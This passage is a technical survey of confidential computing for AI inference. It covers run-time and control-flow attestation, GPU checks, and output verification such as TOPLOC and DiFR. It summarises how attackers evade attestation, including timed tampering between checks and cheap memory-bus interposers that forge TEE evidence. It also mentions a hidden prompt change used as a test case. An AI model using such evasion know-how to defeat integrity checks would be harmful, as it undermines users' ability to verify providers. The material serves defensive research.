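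Keylime, an open-source project, uses these lists for continuous attestation. Its agent regularly sends the list and a signed register value to a verifier on another machine. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested Keylime on a server that measured every file it executed and every file its root user read. Compiling a Linux kernel, which opens many files, did not take noticeably longer with these measurements. Keylime detected violations in under a second and could then revoke the server's network and disk keys. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) shows that Keylime also works inside a confidential VM with a virtual TPM.

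Keeping the list of approved files up to date is harder. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected system updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation. They also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA. Even without those flaws, IMA does not log code that a running program receives over the network and loads directly into memory, because no file is involved.

Detecting changes in memory requires other checks. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner et al., 2026) describes several for the operating-system kernel. One hashes the system-call table, which holds the addresses of the routines that programs use to open files or send data. An attacker who replaces an address can divert every call to that routine through their own code, but the table's hash will no longer match its value at boot. Deeper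 checks follow the pointers between the kernel's data structures to look for inconsistencies. An attacker can still use Linux's tracing features to attach code, called a hook, to a kernel function without changing the table, so a thorough checker must also list the active hooks.

A checker can examine an ordinary program in the same way, by reading its code from memory and comparing it with the approved file. *TPM-Attest* (2026) compares four commercial anti-cheat systems for computer games that do something similar, inspecting memory continuously from a driver in the operating-system kernel. It lists two of them as having rootkit-like visibility of the system, and that much access makes a checker an attractive target for attackers.

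Process-memory checks usually cover only code, because a program's data changes constantly. Attackers can exploit this with return-oriented programming. They overwrite return addresses, the data that tells a program where to continue after each function, to chain together short pieces of its existing code. The check still passes because the code matches the approved file, even though the program now does what the attacker chose.

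### The path through a program

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation to detect such attacks. The verifier first analyses the program and works out which blocks of code can follow one another. It then sends a challenge, and the device runs the program while an isolated measurement engine records each branch in a hash chain:

H_new = H(H_old, N)

N identifies the block that the program is leaving. At the end, the engine signs the final hash together with the challenge.

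Suppose a small server has four blocks: parse a request (11), update the weights (35), generate an answer (48) and reply (52). The toy hash from the measured boot example gives each path a final value.

| What happens | Path | Final hash |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator updates the weights | 11, 35, 52 | 47 |
| A user gets an answer | 11, 48, 52 | 80 |
| A crafted prompt makes the answer block jump to the update block | 11, 48, 35, 52 | 3 |
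| An attacker alters a stored flag, so the server treats a user as an administrator | 11, 35, 52 | 47 |
| An attacker alters a pointer, so the answer block reads another user's text | 11, 48, 52 | 80 |

No valid path gives a 3, so the verifier detects the jump. The altered flag produces a valid path, which is suspicious only if the verifier knows that no administrator sent the request. The altered pointer changes nothing that control-flow attestation records. Abera and colleagues put this last kind of attack out of scope.

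Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the controller of a syringe pump, which has 13,000 instructions. C-FLAT detected all three test attacks, including one that changed the dose without leaving the program's valid paths, because it also reports how often each loop runs. It added 1.2 seconds, or 0.03 percent, to the hour the pump took to dispense half a millilitre. An inference server doesn't have the pump's idle time to absorb such delays. Its software is also far larger and runs many threads at once, whereas C-FLAT handles only single-threaded programs. Abera and colleagues say that listing every possible path through a general program is an open problem.

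### MITRE's framework

The framework by Spina and colleagues combines several of these methods for software in TEEs. MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, wrote it with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary and issued version 0.9.6 as a public review draft dated May 2026. The framework sorts evidence into three layers.

| Layer | What it should establish | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
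|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE is genuine and has approved firmware | Hardware report, firmware versions, debugging status | Pass, fail |
| Image | The machine loaded the approved software | Container digests, signatures, IMA's boot list | Pass, fail |
| Run-time state | The software is still intact and behaves as expected | Kernel-memory checks, new IMA entries, new processes, outgoing connections | Pass, alert, fail |

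A decision matrix combines these verdicts into one. If any active layer fails, the machine fails, and the relying party withdraws its trust, for example by revoking decryption keys. If there is an alert but no failure, the relying party is notified and the machine keeps its access. This lets an operator learn what normal behaviour looks like before blocking anything.

By default, the machine checks its run-time state every 60 seconds, and silence for two intervals counts as a failure. If an attacker alters the system-call table, copies prompts for 10 seconds and restores the table, a check at a random moment has a one-in-six chance of falling within those 10 seconds. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the check altogether. The draft also recommends supporting on-demand checks, which would be harder to avoid if they came without warning.

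In most attestation, the machine sends raw evidence to an outside verifier. The draft instead proposes a "split verifier", which gathers and appraises the evidence inside the TEE or next to it and sends out only a signed verdict. This keeps private memory contents on the machine and avoids exporting gigabytes of data every minute, but outsiders cannot repeat the appraisal. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser "could sign false PASS verdicts with full authority", and recommend measuring the policy it loads. That measurement is also taken at load time, so it would not reveal an appraiser that someone altered later.

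The framework covers accelerators only at the platform layer, and its GPU guidance is optional for conformance. Under that guidance, every GPU produces a report in response to a challenge derived from the same inputs as the CPU's, and the machine fails if any required GPU does. The reports identify firmware and settings, not the kernels in use. The draft leaves evidence about a GPU's behaviour, such as its memory access patterns, to future work with vendors.

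Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises the company's product as an implementation of the run-time layer, so one of the draft's contributors stands to gain from its adoption. The draft nevertheless acknowledges gaps in that layer, for instance that changing a flag such as "isAdmin" in memory would not trigger any of its signals. An intruder who starts a command shell or contacts an unlisted address would probably cause an alert, but one who reads prompts by running code inside the inference engine's own process might not.

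### Why an inference engine is a hard case

Much of an engine such as vLLM or SGLang is written in Python, an interpreted language. The operating-system kernel starts the Python interpreter, which then reads the engine's code from files that IMA may treat as data. Spina and colleagues note that IMA works best for compiled programs and may miss scripts that a service loads or code that it generates while running.

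Engines also compile accelerator kernels while they run, often to suit the model or batch size. The files for these kernels did not exist when a reviewer drew up the reference values. An operator can compile everything in advance and switch off run-time compilation, but may lose speed or flexibility. Plug-ins, adapters and weight updates can also arrive while the engine runs. For weights, the draft recommends authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the file. This protects the weights only until they are in memory.

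The accelerator's memory changes with every token because the engine stores intermediate results there. On a CPU, permission bits mark the memory that the processor may run as code, so a checker can single it out. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA GPUs have no such bit, so any writable region of GPU memory could hold code that the chip will run. In confidential mode, the barriers that keep a hostile operator out of GPU memory also block a legitimate checker on the host.

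A small example shows why hashing all of an engine's memory gives little useful evidence. Suppose the memory holds three numbers: the engine's code, the address where the operating system placed it, and some cached text. Linux normally randomises such addresses at each start to make attacks harder. The toy hash gives these results:

| Run | Code | Address | Cached text | Hash of everything | Hash of the code alone |
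|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, Monday | 80 | 31 | 25 | 90 | 80 |
| Honest, Tuesday | 80 | 64 | 17 | 24 | 80 |
| Altered code | 81 | 31 | 25 | 93 | 81 |
| Approved code, altered cache | 80 | 31 | 26 | 91 | 80 |

The two honest runs give 90 and 24, so the verifier has no reason to treat 93 or 91 as worse. Hashing only the code detects the altered engine but misses the altered cache. The code hash can also differ between honest runs if the engine compiles or selects kernels as it runs.

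### Timing a GPU's answer

In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) tried to check code on a GPU that cannot sign its own report. Their method measures how long the GPU takes to compute a checksum of the checking program itself, an idea earlier researchers had used on CPUs. To stay hidden, malicious code has to do extra work to produce the right checksum, which makes the computation take longer.

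SAGE works in these steps:

1. A verifier in an Intel SGX enclave on the host copies a checking program to the GPU.
2. It sends unpredictable challenges and starts a clock.
3. The program reads its own code in a pseudorandom order and computes a checksum that depends on the challenges. It uses all the GPU's multiprocessors and available registers, so that nothing else can run alongside it without slowing it down.
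4. The verifier computes the same checksum and accepts the GPU's answer only if it is correct and on time.
5. The GPU and the enclave agree on a secret key. The checking program then hashes the kernel that the user wants to run and, if the hash is right, starts it directly, which leaves no opening to swap in another.

The verifier has to know the exact GPU model and clock speed. The program also has to be as fast as the hardware allows, since an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to hide changes. Ivanov and colleagues let the attacker control the host's operating system, but they trust the GPU driver and the CUDA software, which run outside the enclave in their prototype. They leave moving both into the enclave to future work, so an attacker who controls a real host could attack the driver instead.

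On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the verifier rejected anything slower than 0.4964. Adding a single instruction that does nothing raised the time to at least 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. But these timings come from a version that doesn't rewrite any of its own instructions as it runs. SAGE needs this self-modifying code to stop an attacker from running an altered copy of the program while the checksum reads the original.

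| Version of the checksum | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time on the GPU | Time to verify on an Intel CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 99% | 0.49 s | 102 s |
| Self-modifying code | 75% | 0.13 s | 47 s |
| Self-modifying code and an extra inner loop | 100% | 12.4 s | 2,337 s |

Self-modifying code leaves the GPU idle a quarter of the time, which an attacker could exploit. The extra loop removes the idle time, but the verifier then needs 39 minutes to check one answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. No version combines full protection, a tight time limit and reasonable overhead. The researchers blame this partly on NVIDIA's lack of documentation and suggest that a GPU maker could do better.

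The assumptions about timing are also harder to justify in a modern data centre. An attacker could forward the challenge to a faster GPU in another machine. Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay to reveal this, but their time limit leaves about 2.3 milliseconds of slack, and a round trip within a data centre usually takes well under one millisecond.

The user's kernel runs at full speed after the check, but SAGE has to repeat the check before running another kernel. The Blackwell test program described earlier launches about 181 kernels for each token. At half a second each, the checks would add around 90 seconds to every token, unless developers merged the kernels into one.

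*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) mentions a formal analysis of the conditions under which timing-based schemes are provably secure. These include strict time bounds and memory contents that an attacker cannot compress to make room for other code. The analysis did not produce a working system on real hardware.

### Following kernels as they run

SAGE checks a kernel before it starts, so it would miss an attack made while the kernel is running. WarpGuard, which researchers from NVIDIA and two British universities published in July 2026, applies control-flow attestation to the CPU and GPU together. It records which kernel the CPU program launches, from which point in the program and with how many threads. The verifier can then notice if an attacker replaces one approved kernel with another, such as a less precise version. Inside the GPU, WarpGuard records the path of each warp, a group of 32 threads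 that normally execute the same instruction together. This needs far fewer records than following every thread.

Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a known attack in which oversized input overwrites a return address in GPU memory, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. They also ran eight small AI models, such as image classifiers, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a board for robots and other devices. The models ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when every block of code was recorded, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when only function calls were. Recording only function calls may suit a robot with computing power to spare, but even with the smallest slowdown, a commercial service would need about twice as many chips to handle the same load.

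The prototype trusts the operating system, the driver and the CUDA software, and it does not cover kernels compiled at run time or code that an attacker injects. It stores its records in memory that a hijacked kernel might be able to overwrite. It identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that was not designed to resist deliberate forgery. The paper's description of the prototype says the hash covers the position and operation code of each instruction, but elsewhere the paper says it covers all instruction bytes. If the hash omits the operands, an attacker could change a constant in the arithmetic without changing the hash.

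### Who measures the measurer?

Each of these methods depends on a measurer that an attacker might also take over. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, analyses systems that address this by having lower layers measure the layers above them. The lower layers are usually better protected and so harder to corrupt. IMA does not help against an attacker who controls the operating-system kernel, because the kernel does the measuring. According to *PDRIMA*, several later extensions of IMA have the same weakness.

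Suppose an attacker takes over the operating-system kernel of a confidential VM at noon, and a verifier sends a nonce at one o'clock. The agent in the VM can still obtain a genuine hardware signature over the nonce and the startup measurements. The signature proves that a VM started from the approved image can still respond. If the measurements are in a protected register, the attacker cannot erase what IMA recorded before noon, so an unapproved file that helped them break in would still show up.

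Once an attacker controls the kernel at noon, the agent can prove almost nothing about the next hour. The attacker's kernel can skip measuring new files, record the digest of an approved file in place of a malicious one, or show a memory checker a clean copy of an altered page. It can also keep the agent reporting on time, so the alarm for missing reports never goes off. Reports that the verifier received before noon are still useful as evidence, which is a good reason to collect and store them often.

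The measurer is better placed outside the guest's operating system but still inside the TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP has several privilege levels within one confidential VM, and a small service module running at the highest can read the guest's memory directly and hold a virtual TPM whose keys the guest cannot reach. The MITRE draft allows this arrangement, but it also lets the appraiser run in a container beside the workload, where an attacker who controls the shared operating-system kernel could tamper with it.

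The service module still has to interpret the guest's memory correctly, and an attacker who controls the guest may arrange that memory to mislead it. The hardware also measures the module only when the VM starts. After that, the module's integrity depends on its small size, its isolation from the guest and the processor that enforces that isolation.

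## Can the machine's owner forge the evidence?

Attestation depends on a signing key inside a chip, and the chip may belong to the party the user suspects. An owner who extracts that key can forge the evidence on an ordinary laptop. If a verifier sends the nonce 7391 and expects the register value 4, as in the earlier examples, the owner writes a report containing both numbers and the laptop's own public key, then signs it with the extracted key. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches the reference value, and the public key matches the one used for the connection, even though the laptop could be running any software.

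Published source code, transparency logs and formal proofs don't help here, because they describe the software named in the report, which isn't what the laptop is running. Forged reports work from anywhere until the manufacturer revokes the key and verifiers act on the revocation. They also cast doubt on the machine's older reports, since a verifier can't tell whether the chip or the thief signed them.

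An owner can also make the chip sign a false measurement without extracting the key. Researchers demonstrated both kinds of forgery in 2025 and 2026.

### Extracting the key

An interposer is a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and gives an attacker access to the encrypted traffic between them. In September 2025, an attack called WireTap used one to extract a key that signs evidence for Intel's SGX, on a server with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap needed less than $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

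A month later, TEE.fail did the same with DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues put the cost at under $1,000 in *TEE.fail*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Earlier work had cited about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a machine's owner already has.

The researchers took a machine that Intel's attestation system rated fully up to date and extracted the key that certifies the signer of Intel's quotes. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

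The most relevant test for AI services involved dstack, on which Phala and NEAR AI build their confidential services. Chuang and colleagues ran two dstack applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no TEE protection. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation because the researchers, without breaking the GPU's security, presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. A forged CPU report let them avoid running the approved software that would have detected the mismatch.

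Protecting Intel's signing key would not be enough to stop this kind of attack. On Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its data private, the researchers took a node's private key directly from the application's enclave, which gave them the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential VM, even when a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor was switched on. The AMD attack exposes a customer's secrets, but does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD's attestation reports.

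### Making the chip sign a false measurement

Battering RAM, an attack on DDR4 servers that also became public in autumn 2025, altered what the processor read from memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the attackers broke attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP by recording the encrypted launch digest of a legitimate VM and replaying it while a malicious VM was starting. AMD's security processor then attested the malicious VM as legitimate. Keysight wrote on 22 October, six days before TEE.fail appeared, that neither Battering RAM nor WireTap directly applied to DDR5 or Intel TDX.

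DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, brought this active kind of attack to DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for an interposer that drops chosen memory writes, so the processor later reads old data and accepts it as current. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else through software. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, published the designs.

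On Intel TDX, the researchers used lost writes to give their own VM access to memory it should not reach. They then overwrote that VM's launch measurement with that of a legitimate VM. Intel's TDX module signed a valid report for a VM that could contain any backdoor.

The false launch measurement lets the owner falsify the rest of the evidence, because the verifier has no other assurance that the software filling Intel's extendable registers accurately records what runs. In the toy example, a modified bootloader could record the approved digests 12, 47 and 80, run different software, and still show a 4.

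DDRop can also expose someone else's VM. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of switching the victim VM into debug mode, which lets the host copy the VM's memory in readable form. The attacker then restores the original data, and the VM's attestation status does not change. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that this debug-mode attack works only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also works in the stricter mode.

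| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Platforms | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX | Extracted a key and forged evidence |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Read protected data, and got AMD's chip to vouch for a malicious VM |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel's key and forged evidence, and took secrets from an AMD VM |
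| DDRop | $159 in parts | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Got Intel's TDX module to sign a false measurement, and read a victim's memory |

WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop and Battering RAM all require brief physical access and control of the host's software. An attacker who extracts a key with WireTap or TEE.fail can then forge evidence on any computer, long after removing the device used to extract it. DDRop and Battering RAM can produce false evidence only on the machine that was tampered with.

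### Why memory encryption allows this

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Suppose the processor stores a zero at some address and 83 appears on the bus. An observer who knows this can recognise a zero whenever 83 appears for that address again, without breaking the cipher. If the values a program fetches depend on a secret key, recognising them gradually reveals the key.

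Battering RAM and DDRop work because the processor cannot tell whether encrypted data in memory is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. TDX's stricter mode adds a check code to the data, but old data still passes the check if its old code comes with it.

A counter for each block of memory could solve both problems. If the processor raises the counter at every write and includes it in the encryption, the same value encrypts differently each time, and an old block no longer matches the current count. The processor must also protect the counters, usually with a tree of hashes whose root stays inside the chip. Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, protected against replay, but only for up to 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel dropped replay protection to reach a terabyte of protected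 memory on servers.

A rough calculation shows why. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes. An 8-byte counter for each block would use an eighth of the memory. If each node of the tree covers eight nodes below it, the tree needs 12 levels, compared with 8 for 512 megabytes, and a single read could require a check at every level. Caching would avoid many of these checks, but an inference server that constantly moves large amounts of data would still slow down.

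### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD responded similarly to all of these physical attacks that preceded DDRop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel also considers attacks on the memory bus out of scope. Research on AI attestation often does the same. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of large models, excludes both memory-bus attacks and physically swapped GPUs.

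*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, defends this position, arguing that the attacks "confirm rather than refute the placement of physical attacks outside the threat model." It also explains that the company hosting a machine usually runs its hypervisor too, so the customer has to distrust the company's software but trust the company not to tamper with the hardware.

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the exclusion of physical attacks, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly argue that the technology is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say an interposer could reach a server through technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, or orders from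 law enforcement.

The vendors are right that they published this limit before the attacks, and a customer of a large cloud company may reasonably accept it, because the company has a reputation to lose and an attack would involve several employees who might talk. The limit is much harder to accept when an AI provider owns its machines and offers attestation as proof that users need not trust it. The provider is then the main adversary, and it can open its own servers at any time, unobserved, which is the kind of attack the vendors exclude. NEAR AI describes an environment that even the hardware's owner cannot access, which is more than the chipmakers promise.

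### Forging evidence with software alone

Some owners can forge the evidence without opening the machine. The earlier Fabricked attack on AMD's memory routing let a malicious host forge reports. *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack, published in September, in which the host redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The processor's startup checks then pass while important protections remain off, so the host can read a confidential VM's memory or forge valid reports.

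Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD uses a chain of hashes so that old firmware cannot pose as new firmware. With only four levels, the chain would look like this:

level 4 = H(root), level 3 = H(level 4), level 2 = H(level 3), level 1 = H(level 2)

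Firmware at level 1 receives only the last value and cannot reverse the hash to reach level 4, so WhatsApp's client can rely on the level in AMD's certificate. But anyone who has the root can calculate the value for every level. An attacker with the root of a Milan chip can therefore sign reports for any firmware version, including the newest, and the client's certificate check will pass.

The attack begins with a flaw in the chip's read-only boot code. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 but cannot change the code in existing chips. When Shen and Qin reported their extraction of the root, AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", since the attack depends on that earlier flaw. But customers could tolerate the flaw only because they could require newer firmware and verify that the chip was running it. The extraction removes that safeguard, so the prudent policy is to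 reject all evidence from Milan processors.

AMD cannot dismiss these software attacks as physical. Malicious host software is the threat that SEV-SNP exists to stop.

### Knowing which machine it is, and where

Since TDX and SEV-SNP depend on physical security, a user needs a way to tell whether a machine is in a guarded building. Ordinary evidence shows that the chip is genuine, but not whether it is in a data centre or someone's basement.

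One option is for clients to check a list of approved chips. The manufacturer's certificate ties each signing key to a particular processor, so the client can reject a key stolen from an unlisted machine, and an attacker would need access to a listed one. Chuang and colleagues write that several blockchain projects were introducing such lists, or location checks, after TEE.fail. Someone trustworthy still has to establish where each listed chip is. Meta's public list of its machines, for example, comes from Meta itself.

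*Proof of Cloud* proposes a cryptographic link to a cloud provider's premises. It combines evidence from Intel's processor with evidence from a TPM that the provider has certified:

1. The provider certifies the TPMs in its data centre.
2. The TPM signs its record of how the machine started.
3. The processor signs a quote with its own record of the same startup.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the two records.

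When a customer rents a whole physical server, the confidential VM also includes a hash of the TPM-backed signing key in its quote. This prevents a dishonest tenant from running the VM at home while presenting a TPM report from a cloud machine.

The scheme works with Intel TDX but not yet with SEV-SNP, which lacks extendable registers. It assumes that the cloud provider won't tamper with its own servers, on the grounds that the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. It also assumes that no one can forge the processor's signature. An attacker who had stolen an Intel key elsewhere might rent a cloud server, obtain a genuine TPM report and forge a quote to match it. Preventing this would require the provider to vouch for the particular processor too.

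Intel has published a format for this, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, that an operator uses to sign a statement that it controls a given processor. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes it as the most important near-term development, although the tools were not yet available when the essay was published. Smaller hosting companies could also sign such statements, so users would have more than three or four large clouds to choose from.

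The essay also compares the main clouds. When it was written, evidence from a TDX machine at Google did not show that the machine was Google's, and the author could have produced the same evidence by running Google's published firmware at home. Google was reportedly working on a way to link the evidence to its machines. Microsoft's Azure does sign for its machines, but the hardware measures Microsoft's intermediate software, and the customer's operating system appears only in a virtual TPM that this software manages. Amazon signs the evidence for its Nitro Enclaves itself, which makes checking simple but leaves Amazon as the only root of trust.

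Preventing these attacks therefore depends on guards, cameras and locks. Google's data centres have six layers of physical security, and an outsider would struggle to get an interposer past them. An insider might need only a few minutes. The essay puts TEE.fail at 15 minutes, and a news report that Schneier quotes puts it at three.

### Revocation and new hardware

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft. But an attacker who only listens to the memory bus may leave no trace in the machine's status, and the owner has no reason to report the theft. Revocation can also be slow after researchers publish a flaw. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, machines with known SGX vulnerabilities still had trusted status months after disclosure in 2022.

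Revoking every vulnerable model would be drastic, since TEE.fail affects nearly all the server TEEs on sale when it appeared. Revocation does little against DDRop because the key never leaves the chip, so the manufacturer would have to know which machines someone has tampered with. An operator that suspects key theft on an Intel machine can reset the machine, which gives it a new identity and invalidates earlier ownership endorsements, but a dishonest operator would not do this voluntarily.

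Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Lasting protection therefore needs new chips that vary the encryption from one write to the next and detect old data, without losing too much speed or capacity. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. This should make the chip itself harder to probe, but it would not by itself stop TEE.fail or DDRop, which use an interposer outside the chip, on the path to memory.

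### Trusting the manufacturer

A chip that resists tampering by its owner does not protect against its manufacturer. The manufacturer could create a key pair on an ordinary computer and sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine processor. Every report signed with that key would pass verification, even though the processor does not exist. No verifier could detect the fraud from the evidence, because verifiers rely on the manufacturer's certificate to establish that a device is genuine. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's certification key could do the same.

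This does not mean that any manufacturer has done it. A manufacturer that was caught could lose a business worth far more than most of the secrets it would gain, and the same argument supports trust in cloud providers. The argument is weaker if a government compels the company to cooperate and forbids it to talk. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor, and that a US national security letter could force them to hand over keys. The author calls this speculative. Such letters are demands for records, and the essay does not establish that one could force a company to hand over a signing key. But the danger remains even if the company stores no processor keys, because a company that can certify new devices can certify a false one.

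Users also depend on Intel and AMD to decide which attacks count as vulnerabilities, which firmware versions are up to date and which keys to revoke. AMD's reply about Milan shows that a vendor may see no need to act on a forgery that a careful verifier would take seriously.

Requiring evidence from two independent companies reduces this dependence. Apple does this for parts of its service in Google's data centres, and *Proof of Cloud* adds the cloud provider's signature to Intel's. The two signatures help only if they cover the same machine and the same software. If one company vouches for the building and the other for the code, a false statement from either can still mislead the user.

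Using several machines from different manufacturers improves integrity but weakens privacy. A user can send the same prompt to each machine and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences, and a single uncompromised machine may be enough to expose a false result. But each additional machine that receives the prompt is another place it can leak from.

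## Can the outputs be checked instead of the machine?

A user can also test the answers without trusting the inference stack. Someone runs the approved model on the same prompt and compares the results. A dishonest operator can't pass this test by forging evidence about the machine, because the test doesn't use any. The comparison is difficult because honest operators running the same weights often get different answers, even at a temperature of 0, where the engine always picks the most probable token.

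### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and the score for "Call" in the chest-pain example is the sum of a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = −99.

- (a + b) + c: 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and 100 − 99 = 1.
- a + (b + c): 0.4 − 99 = −98.6, and 100 − 98.6 = 1.4.

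If "Rest" has a score of 1.2, a machine using the first order answers "Rest" and one using the second answers "Call". Real rounding errors are far smaller and change the choice only when the top two scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. But a long answer contains many close choices.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests the accelerator processes together. With many requests, each core can add up one request's numbers by itself. With few requests, a kernel may split a single sum across several cores to keep them busy and then combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. Users cannot control how many other requests arrive at the same time, so one machine can answer the same prompt differently at different times.

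The lab prompted the model Qwen3-235B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

*MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered 0.32 to 0.59 percent of tokens in two Llama models. If each token independently has a 0.4 percent chance of changing, a 200-token answer has about a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of containing at least one change. After a change, the model continues from different text, so every later token may differ too (*LLM-42*, 2026). The number format matters even more. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du (2026) ran six models in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and 49 to 100 percent of prompts gave different outputs.

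Developers can remove the variation by fixing the order of additions. With kernels that do this, all 1,000 of the lab's answers were identical, though a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang added a deterministic mode in September 2025, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent. With deterministic inference, an auditor who has the same hardware and software could rerun a request and look for an exact match.

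These modes do not yet work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the engines' raw token scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every test, but on Gemma 3 4B every deterministic configuration of vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches. Auditors face a particular problem because an engine generates an answer one token at a time, whereas they save time by feeding in the finished text all at once, which can involve different kernels or a different order of additions. With one set of attention kernels, SGLang's deterministic mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between these two methods on Llama.

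The researchers' own engine, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The researchers formally verified that its scheduling, cache and kernels cannot change the scores. It is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. Exact matching still requires the auditor to copy the provider's configuration, which is hard when a provider uses its own kernels on several kinds of chip. Most practical checks therefore allow for rounding differences.

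### Recomputing an answer with a tolerance

TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, compares values inside the model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe how it works:

1. As the provider generates an answer, its software looks at the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and picks out the 128 largest values.
2. It packs their positions and sizes into a 258-byte record and sends the records along with the answer.
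3. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and finds the same values for itself.
4. The verifier compares the two sets. Computers store such values in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent and leading digits. The verifier accepts the answer if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the leading digits are close.

The method uses large values because rounding disturbs small ones most. In tests with different GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. Substituting another model changed at least 125. The hardest prompt change to detect, a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, changed at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments. However, Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic are hard to tell apart, and that light fine-tuning or small prompt changes may escape detection.

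Checking an output is faster than generating it because the verifier processes all the tokens in parallel. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with the help of untrusted computers, says verification can be up to 100 times faster. The verifier can also check a random sample of the answers, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. A computer's owner does not know which answers the verifier will check, so cheating on any of them is risky.

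TOPLOC shows that the approved model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, run the approved model over it once, and send genuine records from that run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking how the engine chose each token.

Many engines sample by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

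chosen token = the i with the largest score_i + T × noise_i

T is the temperature, and a starting number called the seed determines the noise. A verifier who knows the seed can work out which token the engine should have chosen. Suppose "Call" has a score of 2 and "Rest" a score of 1, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so an honest engine chooses "Call". An engine with 4-bit weights might compute scores of 1.8 and 1.3, which give totals of 2.1 and 2.4, and choose "Rest". The verifier then records the gap between the honest engine's totals, 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2.

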